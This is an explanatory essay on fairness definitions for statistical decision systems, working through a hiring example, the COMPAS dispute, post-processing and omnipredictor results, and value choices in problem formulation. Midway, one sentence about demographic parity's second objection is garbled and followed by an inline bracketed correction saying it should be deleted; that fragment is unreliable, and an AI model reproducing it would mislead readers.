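# How engineers should handle contested social values when they design fair systems

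## What is a fairness definition, and why can a system not satisfy them all?

Fairness-aware design is the practice of building systems that score, rank or select people so that the results meet a stated standard of equal treatment between groups. Most of these systems are statistical models that learn from past cases. Lenders use them to estimate who will repay a loan, courts who will reoffend, and employers who will do well in a job. The groups usually differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex for which the law or social norms limit treating people differently.

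A fairness definition is a precise, usually statistical, condition that a system must meet to count as fair between groups. For example, a hiring system might have to select the same share of male applicants as female applicants. A metric is the number that measures how far a system misses the condition, such as a gap of 12 percentage points between the two hiring rates. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, describes the main work of algorithmic fairness as writing such definitions, tuning algorithms to meet them and auditing algorithms for violations. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, tabulate twenty measures and note that they are often incompatible.

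An engineer who leaves the protected attribute out of the data and builds the most accurate model possible still ends up favouring some fairness definitions over others. Any system that accepts some people and rejects others has a selection rate and an error rate for each group, whether or not anyone calculates them, and those rates will meet some definitions and violate others. Green points out that machine-learning models typically satisfy one family of definitions by default, which includes calibration and predictive parity. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, also call leaving out the protected attribute ineffective, because other features in the data can stand in for it (a postcode often reveals race, and a list of hobbies may reveal sex).

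### A hiring example

Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. A model scores each applicant High or Low. In both groups, 80% of the applicants with a High score would do the job well, as would 20% of those with a Low score. However, 500 applicants in group A have a High score, compared with 200 in group B. The employer hires everyone with a High score.

Call an applicant who would do the job well "capable", and assume for now that the employer's records of good performance are accurate. The figures then come out like this:

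| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High scorers (capable among them) | 500 (400) | 200 (160) |
| Low scorers (capable among them) | 500 (100) | 800 (160) |
| Capable applicants in all | 500 | 320 |
| Base rate: share of applicants who are capable | 50% | 32% |
| Share of applicants hired | 50% | 20% |
| Share of hires who do the job well | 80% | 80% |
| Share of capable applicants hired | 80% | 50% |
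| Share of incapable applicants hired | 20% | 5.9% |

The employer used one cutoff for everyone and never looked at group membership. Whether the result is fair depends on which row of the table one uses to judge it.

### Five definitions

To state the definitions exactly, let Y = 1 for a capable applicant and Y = 0 for an incapable one. Let Ŷ = 1 if the employer hires the applicant and Ŷ = 0 if not. S is the applicant's score and G is the applicant's group. The expression P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) is the probability of being hired among the capable members of group A. The bar means "among", and the conditions after it specify which applicants to count.

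Demographic parity holds when the employer selects each group at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The example fails it badly, with rates of 50% and 20%. The condition does not include Y, so it does not depend on who would do the job well. A looser version, based on a rule of thumb from US employment law, allows the ratio of the two rates to fall somewhat below 1.

Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed as an alternative, applies the comparison only to people who would succeed:

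P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

The example fails this condition too, because a capable applicant from group A has an 80% chance of a job and an equally capable applicant from group B has a 50% chance. The same paper defines a stricter condition, equalized odds, which also requires that incapable applicants have the same chance in each group. The example fails that as well, since their chance is 20% in one group and 5.9% in the other.

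Predictive parity turns the question round. It starts from the people the employer hired and compares how many of them succeed:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

On this definition the employer has done nothing wrong, since 80% of hires succeed in either group.

Calibration is the corresponding condition for the score itself, before anyone sets a cutoff. A given score has to mean the same chance of success in each group, for every value s that the score can take:

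P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B)

The example is built to satisfy this. Chouldechova (2017) notes in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a given cutoff, though the two conditions are nearly the same when there are only two scores. High might instead cover two finer scores, one meaning a 90% chance of success and the other 70%. If most of group A's High scorers had the 90% score and most of group B's had the 70% score, group A's hires would succeed more often, even though each score meant the same thing in both groups.

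Individual fairness drops groups altogether. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment, and write it as

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where x and y are any two people. M(x) is the set of chances that the system gives person x, such as a 70% chance of a job and a 30% chance of rejection. D is the distance between two such sets of chances; for a yes-or-no decision it can be simply the difference between the two people's chances of a job. And d is a number from 0 to 1 for how different the two people are with respect to the task. Two applicants may differ in their chances only as much as they differ in what matters for the job.

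Whether a hiring rule is fair then depends on how d is set. The employer in the example gives High scorers a 100% chance and Low scorers none, a difference of 1, which is acceptable only if High and Low scorers are as unlike each other as two applicants can be. If someone instead set the distance at 0.6, the gap between an 80% and a 20% chance of success, the same rule would be unfair to Low scorers, who ought to have at least a 40% chance if High scorers are certain of a job. Dwork and colleagues call justifying access to such a distance one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They envision that a regulator would typically impose it, or a civil rights organisation would propose it, and that it would stay public and open to revision. They also prove that treating similar individuals similarly produces demographic parity only when the two groups contain a similar mix of people,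 as measured by d, which groups A and B do not.

### Why the definitions conflict

The employer could look for a better rule, but for some combinations of definitions, no rule can satisfy them all. A short counting argument shows why.

Take a group of N applicants. Four quantities describe what happens to it:

- p is the base rate, the share of applicants who are capable.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of capable applicants whom the employer hires.
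- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of incapable applicants whom the employer hires.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of hires who turn out to be capable.

Equal opportunity means equal TPR in the two groups, equalized odds means equal TPR and equal FPR, and predictive parity means equal PPV.

The group has pN capable applicants, so the employer hires TPR × pN of them. Those people make up a fraction PPV of all hires, which means that the total number of hires is TPR × pN / PPV. The remaining fraction, 1 − PPV, consists of incapable people. Divide their number by the number of incapable applicants, (1 − p)N, and N cancels out:

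FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Chouldechova published this identity, writing the last term as one minus the false negative rate, which is the same quantity. It holds however the employer chooses. In group A it gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%, and in group B 0.47 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 5.9%, as in the table.

If predictive parity holds, PPV is the same in both groups, and so is the middle term. The first term, the odds that an applicant is capable, is 1 in group A and 0.47 in group B. If TPR is also equal, group B's FPR must be 47% of group A's. If FPR is equal instead, group B's TPR must be more than twice group A's. Predictive parity and equalized odds therefore cannot both hold when base rates differ.

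The identity does not rule out satisfying both predictive parity and equal opportunity, because equal opportunity does not require equal FPRs. The employer could satisfy both by turning away some of group A's High scorers, though this would mean rejecting capable people. The conflict returns if the employer also wants demographic parity. A group's selection rate is its number of hires divided by N, which equals p × TPR / PPV. If TPR and PPV are equal across groups but base rates differ, selection rates must differ too, so an employer may be able to satisfy two of these three definitions at once but not all three.

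Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for scores from 0 to 1, with no cutoff, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They require strict calibration, meaning that a person who scores 0.8 has an 80% chance of being capable, whichever group they belong to. They also require the average score of capable people to be the same in both groups, and likewise the average score of incapable people.

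The proof is short enough to follow in the example. If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of capable people in it: group A's 500 scores of 0.8 and 500 scores of 0.2 add up to 500. Let x be the average score of incapable applicants and y the average score of capable ones, and require both averages to be the same in the two groups. Then

Group A: 500x + 500y = 500

Group B: 680x + 320y = 320

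The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1. Every incapable applicant scores 0 and every capable one scores 1, which is perfect prediction. In the example, capable applicants average only 0.68 in group A and 0.50 in group B. The model therefore underrates capable people in both groups, and more so in group B, even though each score matches the share of applicants with that score who are capable.

The proof also shows two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates. If two groups of the same size have the same number of capable people, the two equations become identical and many values of x and y solve them. A model can then meet all three conditions, but it won't necessarily do so. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even a score that only comes close to meeting all three conditions requires data that come close to one of the two exceptions. They add that the result also applies to human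 decision-makers, so replacing the model with a hiring committee would not help.

Even a perfect predictor violates demographic parity when the share of capable people differs between groups. An employer with a flawless model would hire all 500 capable people in group A and all 320 in group B, for selection rates of 50% and 32%. Hardt and colleagues consider this a serious flaw in demographic parity, because a prediction that matches the actual outcome "can hardly be considered discriminatory". They also object that an employer can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it selects the same percentage of each.

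The second objection seems to me-proof in either direction: it is a fact about what the condition leaves out.

[Correction: the sentence just above is garbled and should be deleted. The text continues here.]

The objection about careless selection is sound, since demographic parity does not depend on who would do the job well. Whether the objection about perfect prediction holds depends on what caused the gap in base rates. In Green's example of college admissions, racial groups have had unequal schooling, so judging every applicant accurately by one standard perpetuates the inequality. Someone who favours demographic parity for that reason is objecting to the base rates themselves, and a more accurate model would not answer that objection. The case for demographic parity also depends on the setting. Chouldechova considers it well suited to employment and admissions but hard to justify for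 predictions of reoffending.

Green goes further and argues that the dilemma comes from studying decisions in isolation. Base rates are facts about a society, and the society can reduce the disparities that feed into a decision and soften the harm to those who lose out. This argument is right within limits. It matters to a legislature or to an employer who plans years ahead, but an employer with 2,000 applications to answer this month still has base rates of 50% and 32%, and so still faces the dilemma.

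### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became public through a dispute about criminal justice. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial score that rates each defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, since renamed Equivant, sold the score, and Broward County in Florida used it mainly in deciding whether to release people before trial.

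For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters matched the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 to criminal records and checked who was arrested again within two years. They counted every score above 4 as "higher risk". Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have a higher-risk score (45% against 23%). Among those who did reoffend, black defendants were less likely than white defendants to have a low score (28% against 48%).

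A high score hurts a defendant, whereas it helps an applicant in the hiring example. In that example's terms, ProPublica's main complaint was a failure of equal opportunity. Among people who would stay out of trouble, 77% of white defendants but only 55% of black defendants got the favourable low score.

Northpointe replied that the score was racially neutral, relying on figures that ProPublica had also published. Among defendants with a higher-risk score, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, which is close to predictive parity. Chouldechova confirmed that COMPAS was approximately calibrated and met predictive parity at cutoffs of 4 and above. She also found that error rates differed between black and white defendants across the range of cutoffs, including the higher one that some of ProPublica's critics preferred.

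Both sides calculated correctly. In ProPublica's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the odds term in the identity is 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. Because PPV was nearly equal for the two groups, at least one of their error rates had to differ. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported later in 2016 that four groups of scholars had independently reached this conclusion.

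There were ways to change the pattern, but each had a drawback. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for black defendants to the white rate, while holding PPV at the white level of 59%, would mean missing around 70% of black reoffenders, up from 28%. She also tried giving up predictive parity by reinterpreting the scores so that they were wrong equally often about both groups. ProPublica reported that this left predictive accuracy at 59% for white defendants and raised it to 69% for black defendants. A higher-risk label would then mean something different depending on the defendant's race, and a white defendant with that label could complain of being held to a harsher standard.

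The error rates matter because they affect penalties. Suppose a court gave the maximum sentence to everyone with a higher-risk score and the minimum to everyone else. Chouldechova shows that, among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average sentences would equal the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum sentences. With ProPublica's rates and sentences twelve months apart, black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who would not reoffend.

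According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica made a data processing mistake that raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also affected the predictive values, so the base rates and PPVs above should be read with some caution. It had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, and the disparity that started the dispute remains after the correction.

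*This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) attributes the bitterness of the dispute partly to a lack of clarity about how each side was assessing fairness. Clearer terms would have improved the argument but not ended it, because the two sides would still have disagreed about which errors matter most.

Which side people take in that disagreement tends to depend on their position. In *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, Wong draws on the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan to observe that judges care about how often a high-risk label proves correct, while defendants care about their chance of getting one by mistake. The hiring example divides people in a similar way. The employer bears the cost of bad hires and can point to the 80% figure for both groups, but a capable applicant from group B can object to having a 50% chance of a job when a counterpart in group A has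 80%.

Choosing between these definitions is a value judgment that facts and mathematics do not settle, because it depends on what matters and to whom. Kleinberg and colleagues say they make no recommendation on how to handle such conflicts, and Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. The employer with two groups of applicants still has to hire somebody, so the remaining questions are which definition should give way and who has the right to decide.

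## How far can engineers separate prediction from the choice of what is fair?

One answer is that engineers should make the predictions and let somebody else choose. In the hiring example, they would report that a High scorer has an 80% chance of doing the job well and a Low scorer 20%. The employer, a regulator or some other body would then use those figures to decide whom to hire.

The idea of separating prediction from value judgments is older than machine learning. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid value judgments, because whether evidence is strong enough to accept a hypothesis depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses, but only say how probable each one is.

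Jeffrey's main example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A physician has to decide whether to give it to a child, and a vet whether to give it to a pet monkey. Suppose tests make it 95% probable that the batch is safe. If a bad dose does h times as much harm as a good dose does good, then giving the vaccine makes sense when the probability p that it is safe satisfies

p > h/(1 + h)

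If a scientist reports a 95% probability that the batch is safe, a physician who sets h at 99 should refuse it, because the physician needs a probability above 99%. A vet who sets h at 9 needs only 90% and should use it. If the scientist simply declared the batch safe or unsafe, one of them would get bad advice.

Jeffrey granted that several difficulties might be fatal to this view. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence gives a hypothesis a probability. It would be hard to put into practice, and it does not look much like science, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations without attaching a probability to them. Rudner had also objected that reporting a probability of 95% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 95%. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but his answer offers little help to someone who has to report a number.

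Engineers are in a better position than Jeffrey's scientists on most of these points. Their models routinely produce probabilities, and engineers can check these by counting how many people with a score of 80% turn out to be capable. Rudner's objection still applies, but the practical objections are much weaker.

### From a score to a decision

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) works out this division for courts that decide whom to detain before trial. Its formula carries over to hiring. Let p be an applicant's chance of doing the job well, and let c be the cost of a hire, measured in units of the value of one good hire. Each hire then adds p − c on average, so the employer does best by hiring exactly those applicants whose p is above c. Because c is the same for all applicants, the cutoff is the same for both groups.

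The data do not determine c, so employers with the same scores can need different cutoffs. If a bad hire costs h times what a good hire brings in, c is Jeffrey's h/(1 + h). An employer who thinks the two amounts are equal should set the cutoff at 50% and hire the High scorers. One who thinks a bad hire costs five times what a good one brings in should set it at 83% and hire no one. One who thinks a bad hire costs a fifth of what a good one brings in should set it at 17%, which makes even Low scorers worth hiring.

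A fairness definition adds a second choice. Hardt and colleagues proposed to handle it by post-processing, which means leaving the trained model alone and adjusting only what happens to its scores:

1. Engineers train the most accurate score they can, without any fairness definition.
2. From past cases with known outcomes and group membership, they calculate the true and false positive rates that each possible cutoff would produce in each group.
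3. Somebody chooses a fairness definition and says how much each kind of error costs.
4. The engineers find the cutoffs, one for each group, that meet the definition at the lowest cost. If no cutoff gives exactly the right rate, they use a lottery among the applicants at the margin.

After that, a decision requires only the applicant's score and group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that such rules are the best available for demographic parity and for equal false positive rates, if the scores vary continuously. Using a different cutoff for each group may be unlawful, depending on the country and the purpose.

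### Three ways to fill 700 jobs

The employer in the example used a single cutoff and hired 700 people, 500 from group A and 200 from group B. Suppose the employer has 700 jobs to fill whichever rule it adopts.

Demographic parity requires 350 hires from each group, since the groups are the same size. The employer draws 350 of group A's 500 High scorers by lot, and 280 of those hired will do the job well. Group B has only 200 High scorers, so the employer hires all of them and draws another 150 people from the group's Low scorers. Of these hires, 160 High scorers and 30 Low scorers will do the job well, which makes 190 good hires from group B and 470 in all.

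For equal opportunity, let a be the number of High scorers hired from group A. The employer fills the other 700 − a jobs from group B, with 200 High scorers and 500 − a Low scorers. The share of capable applicants hired has to be the same in both groups:

0.8a/500 = (160 + 0.2(500 − a))/320

The solution is a ≈ 365, which leaves about 335 jobs for group B.

| Rule | Hired from A | Hired from B | Good hires | Capable applicants hired (A, B) | Hires who do the job well (A, B) |
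| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single cutoff | 500 | 200 | 560 | 80%, 50% | 80%, 80% |
| Demographic parity | 350 | 350 | 470 | 56%, 59% | 80%, 54% |
| Equal opportunity | about 365 | about 335 | about 479 | 58%, 58% | 80%, 56% |

The engineer supplies this table, and someone else picks the row. Nothing in the choice of row requires knowledge of machine learning.

The table also shows how many good hires each choice gives up. Moving away from the single cutoff means replacing High scorers from group A with Low scorers from group B, and each replacement loses 0.6 of a good hire on average. The employer gives up four good hires from group A for each additional one from group B. Someone who prefers equal opportunity has to accept that tradeoff or value something besides the number of good hires. The loss is this large because the example has only two scores. With finer scores, the employer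 could start by replacing people just above the cutoff with people just below it, which would lose far fewer good hires per replacement.

Hardt and colleagues calculated how different fairness rules would affect a lender's profit, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They assumed the lender profits from any borrower with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. One cutoff for all races would have earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%.

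Equalized odds is expensive because the lender has to classify every group as poorly as the one it classifies worst. In the hiring example, the employer would also have to classify group A less accurately. To fill 700 jobs, it would have to hire about 35 of group A's Low scorers and turn away about 150 of its High scorers so that the group's error rates matched group B's. The employer would make about 469 good hires, slightly fewer than under demographic parity.

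In criminal justice, the harms fall on other people. Corbett-Davies and colleagues built their own risk score from the records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where the COMPAS dispute arose, and compared rules that each detained 30% of them. They estimated that demographic parity would lead to 9% more violent crime by released defendants than the single cutoff, and that 17% of the people it detained would be low-risk defendants whom the single cutoff would have released. But the single cutoff detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Even among defendants who did not later commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of those who were black and 14% of those who were white. These estimates cover only the immediate effects of detention, not its effects on a defendant's later life or on a neighbourhood.

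### Does a fair rule need a different model?

Hardt and colleagues proved that, in ideal conditions, the best fair rule can use the most accurate model. If it needed a different model, engineers could not separate prediction from the choice of what is fair.

Suppose the score captures everything in the applications that bears on success, and an elaborate rule that uses every detail of each application satisfies equal opportunity. If 70% of group A's High scorers get a job under this rule, the employer could replace the rule with a lottery that gives each of them a 70% chance, and do the same for every other combination of score and group. On average, the employer would still hire the same number of people from each group, and the same number of capable people, because nothing else in an application helps to tell which people with the same score are capable. All the rates therefore stay the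 same, so the lottery satisfies equal opportunity with the same number of hiring mistakes, on average, as the elaborate rule.

The proof works for any definition that depends only on people's groups, their outcomes and the decisions about them. These include demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity. The proof does not cover individual fairness, which depends on how similar two applicants are.

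Hardt and colleagues showed that a nearly perfect score leads to a nearly optimal fair rule, but no real score captures everything. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017), which Srebro co-wrote after helping to propose post-processing, showed that correcting a model after training can give results far from the best possible. It concluded that engineers need to build the fairness definition into the training.

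Hundreds of papers then offered ways to improve on post-processing. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested some of the best-known ones. They trained about 11,000 models, most of them on US census survey data, to predict outcomes such as income and employment. Some of the methods altered the data before training, and others built a fairness constraint into the training. Earlier comparisons had often been misleading because the methods started from models of different quality. Cruz and Hardt therefore undid each model's fairness adjustment and compared the models without it.

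They then took the most accurate model for each task and varied only its group cutoffs. This matched or beat every other method they tested, at every level of disparity in error rates. The main experiments used tables of facts such as age and education, on which standard methods already predict about as well as anyone can. For such data, the counterexamples to post-processing seem to matter little in practice. An employer whose model analyses interview videos has less reason to expect the same result.

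Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, reached a similar conclusion without using fairness definitions. They imagine a social planner, an idealised decision-maker who wants good outcomes and may give extra weight to those of a disadvantaged group. The planner has a fixed number of places and fills them in order of weight multiplied by predicted outcome. In the hiring example, if a good hire from group B counts w times as much as one from group A, then a Low scorer from group B is worth 0.2w and a High scorer from group A is worth 0.8. The planner prefers the Low scorer only if w is above 4. But 0.2 and 0.8 remain the best estimates of the outcomes whatever w is. The economists call this "equity irrelevance": the planner's values change the decision rule but give no reason to change the prediction.

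The planner would therefore let the model use group membership and every other informative characteristic, since removing any of them could only lose information. Many people's first instinct is instead to hide race and sex from the model.

In *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the same economists split the gap between two groups' average predictions into differences in base rates, in how accurately the records measure the outcome, and in the model's errors. Engineers can reduce the last two with better data. In the hiring example, the records and scores are accurate by assumption, so the whole gap is a difference in base rates, which better engineering would not remove.

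A real employer may not share the planner's aims and may even want to discriminate. Rambachan and colleagues therefore propose that firms disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule. A regulator could then see which characteristics predict performance and whether a firm departed from the rule its own predictions supported. In their model, when firms disclose this information, it is best to let them use any characteristic that helps prediction. All of this assumes that society and the firm agree on which outcome to predict, an assumption that Rambachan and colleagues acknowledge and leave for future research.

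### One predictor for many purposes

Risk scores can be calibrated within each group and still be designed to favor one of them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe an official who wants to release every white defendant. In both races 20% of defendants would reoffend, and the official detains anyone with a risk score above 30%. For black defendants, the official uses information such as prior arrests to assign scores of 10%, 20% or 40%. For white defendants, the official ignores that information and gives everyone a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated for both races and the cutoff is the same, but the official detains the black defendants who score 40% and releases every white defendant.

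A stronger condition, multicalibration, makes this trick much harder. *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2023) defines a score as multicalibrated if it is right on average at each value it takes, within every group in a large collection of overlapping groups. If one of those groups is white defendants with many prior arrests, and more than 20% of them reoffend, a flat score of 20% is not multicalibrated. In hiring, a High score might mean an 80% chance of success across group B but 90% for its younger members and 70% for its older ones. Ordinary calibration would allow this difference, but multicalibration would rule it out if the collection included those age groups.

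Multicalibration also helps with the division of labour. Engineers normally train a model to minimise a particular loss function, which is a formula for how heavily each error counts. Gopalan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Omnipredictors* that engineers can train a predictor, which they called an omnipredictor, before anyone has chosen the formula. Once somebody chooses the formula, the engineers convert each score into an action with a simple function, such as "hire if the score is above h/(1 + h)", without retraining the model.

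The guarantee compares the adapted omnipredictor with a benchmark class of rules that the engineers fix in advance. For any loss function in a broad family, the omnipredictor does almost as well as the best rule in that class, even if someone picked the rule knowing the loss function from the start. The reasoning resembles the lottery argument, but it needs only a score that the benchmark rules cannot improve on, rather than a perfect one. Multicalibration ensures that, among people with the same score, no rule in the class can do much to separate the capable from the incapable, so a rule that treats those people differently gains almost nothing.

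The original result covered loss functions that are convex and Lipschitz, which roughly means that the loss curves upwards and never jumps. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes a later version that does not require convexity and needs less than full multicalibration. It also extends the idea to losses that depend on information about the individual. By then, Hu and colleagues had adapted omnipredictors to problems with constraints, including fairness definitions, so that someone can impose the constraint after training.

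These results come close to a mathematical version of Jeffrey's proposal, but someone still has to choose the groups, the family of objectives and the benchmark class before training. If a regulator later asks about older women in group B and nobody listed them as a group, the guarantee does not cover them. And if every rule in the benchmark class is poor, a predictor that matches the best of them may be poor as well. Whoever will choose the fairness definition therefore needs a say before the engineers start, at least about which groups matter.

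### Two attempts to organise the division

LinkedIn has made a version of this division its policy. Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023) argue in *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* that engineers should not have to make trade-offs between fairness definitions, because they cannot be expected to know enough about each product's context. The company sums up its approach as "AI Fairness = Equal AI Treatment + Product Equity". Engineers are responsible for equal treatment, which means calibration (LinkedIn calls it predictive parity) when a model allocates scarce opportunities. Product teams are responsible for equity, which includes efforts to improve outcomes for disadvantaged groups.

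Suppose a recruiter's search returns 80 men and 20 women, and women are 20% of the qualified candidates. The engineers would leave the scores unchanged, but a product team might add a notice that women are underrepresented in the results, suggest broader search criteria, or reorder the list so that each page reflects the mix of qualified candidates.

The company tested the engineering half on a feature that recommends profiles similar to the one a member is viewing. Women went on to make more connections than men with the same score, so the model was underrating them. The engineers first tried to correct this without using gender. Adding a large set of other features reduced the gap only from 13.3% to 13.1%, and the best method that ignored gender reduced it to 10.7%. Recalibrating the scores separately for men and women removed the gap in offline tests. In a live experiment, clicks and other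 actions on profiles rose by 2%. The team also checked whether greater visibility exposed women to more unwanted contact. Women accepted 23% of connection requests, up from 20%, and reported slightly fewer.

In this case fairness and accuracy did not conflict. The harder cases arise when calibrated scores still leave one group with far fewer opportunities, and the paper defers the details of how product teams handle them to later work. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues admit that calibration may preserve the status quo and could even harm underrepresented groups, and they call adopting it a "conscious choice". LinkedIn now makes that choice instead of individual engineers. By LinkedIn's account, Google has chosen differently and aims to close gaps in false positive rates.

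The framework lacks a way to justify the default. In *Measuring the right thing*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) propose one that moves from a concept to a conception to a metric. The concept is fairness, a conception is a worked-out interpretation of it, and "metric" covers both the fairness definition and its measurement. Under their proposal, engineers should first choose the conception that best serves the purpose of having the concept in that setting, and only then decide what to measure.

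Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's main example draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that positions should be open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and that any remaining inequalities should benefit the worst-off. For loans, they focus on how errors affect the worst-off. Simulations suggest that the most harmful error for a borrower is getting a loan they cannot repay, and that a bank can increase such errors in a disadvantaged group by equalising approval rates. They therefore favour equal false positive rates over demographic parity.

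For hiring, Rawls gives equality of opportunity priority over benefit to the worst-off. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp take this to mean that an applicant's social background should have no causal effect on their chances. None of the three rows in the hiring table measures that effect, so someone who reasons carefully about values may ask for a row that the engineers have not supplied. The proof that post-processing is enough does not cover a causal definition either, because such a definition depends on how the applicants got their qualifications.

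The method makes the reasons for a choice visible, but it does not determine which conception to adopt. In car insurance, for example, solidarity can mean that everyone shares all risks equally, which requires equal premiums. It can also mean that only people with similar risks share the cost of bad luck, which requires premiums that match expected claims in every group. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp accept that choosing between such conceptions will remain difficult, and they advise being open about which one an assessment uses and why.

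The case for dividing the work is strong when the records capture what people mean by doing the job well, the score is accurate for every group that matters, and the fairness definition depends only on groups, outcomes and decisions. A disagreement about fairness then doesn't call for a different model. The employer can use the same 2,000 scores for every row of the table and switch rows next year without retraining anything. Critics can hold the engineers responsible for the accuracy of the figures and the employer responsible for the choice of row.

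## Which value choices remain inside the technical work?

The employer in the hiring example could compare three rules only because the scores already existed. Somebody had already decided to build a scoring model, chosen a record to use as the measure of good performance, collected data, trained the model and decided how to report its results. Some of those decisions may have involved value choices that the employer never saw.

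### Why accepting a result involves values

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) gave the classic reason to expect value choices in technical work. How much evidence a scientist needs before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want far more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers now use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of going beyond the evidence and being wrong when an error has consequences.

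Rudner found the same choice in ordinary statistics. A researcher who tests at the 5% level accepts a one-in-twenty chance of announcing an effect when there is none. According to a textbook he quoted, the usual levels had become established without any rigid theoretical justification.

Jeffrey's answer, that scientists should report probabilities and let others act on them, works well for the cutoff in the hiring example. But later philosophers extended the inductive risk argument to the probabilities themselves. Karaca (2021) recounts in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* that Heather Douglas argued that scientists also run inductive risks when they accept data, methods and interpretations. Daniel Steel added that nobody can work out a probability without first accepting some data and a probability model. An engineer who reports that an applicant has an 80% chance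 of success has already accepted that the employer's past appraisals are good enough to learn from.

Karaca focuses on training, where many different models fit the same data and engineers choose among them by minimising a formula that assigns a penalty to each kind of error. The data do not show how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to raise a false alarm, so Karaca concludes that whoever sets the penalties makes a social value judgment. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, similarly objects to the assumption that values enter only through the data and the final decisions, because this assumption overlooks choices inside the design.

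Sterkenburg (2025) argues in *Values in machine learning* that some of these arguments are too quick. Even if the data do not single out one model, engineers may have epistemic reasons for their choice, meaning reasons to do with getting the right answer. For example, they might prefer a simple model because it is less likely to fit noise in the data. But Sterkenburg also finds that applying such reasons in practice inevitably involves other kinds of value judgments. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) quotes the view that philosophers of science have largely settled the debate in favour of values having some role, but leaves open whether the debate is over.

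None of this tells an engineer which choices in a particular project could go to somebody else. That depends on the step.

### Deciding what problem to solve

Turning a vague request into a solvable problem is a large part of engineering. An employer who asks for better staff has not yet said whether the model should predict who will get a good appraisal after a year, who will stay for three years, or who would do well after training. Before Rudner, people who thought science involved values often argued that scientists have to choose which problems to study. Their opponents replied that this choice comes before the science starts, and Rudner thought the argument too frail to rely on. The opponents' reply is less convincing for engineering, because defining the problem is part of the job.

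Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, quote Passi and Barocas, who hold that the fairness of a data science project often depends as much on how people formulate the problem as on the resulting model. Passi and Barocas add that people rarely have values explicitly in mind when they formulate it.

How engineers formulate a problem also limits the options they consider. Research on risk scores for defendants awaiting trial usually assumes that a court can either release or detain each person, and then looks for the fairest way to choose. Green calls this formal algorithmic fairness and objects that it leaves out whether courts should detain people for their predicted risk at all. Even a perfectly accurate score would lead courts to detain black defendants at a higher rate, because past and present discrimination has left more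 of them in conditions that lead to crime.

Courts have alternatives to detention before trial. Green reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking it for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. Some American programmes respond to high risk with social and material support, which has reduced reoffending. Green also cites research in which detention made defendants less likely to commit crimes in the short term but more likely to later, with no net effect.

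The hiring example has a similar omission. Suppose a training course would raise Low scorers' chance of doing the job well from 20% to 60%. Under demographic parity, the employer replaces 150 High scorers from group A with 150 Low scorers from group B. With the course, each replacement would reduce the expected number of good hires by 0.2 instead of 0.6, for a total loss of 30 instead of 90. The employer might still decide that the course was too expensive, but the earlier comparison of three rules gave them no reason to consider it.

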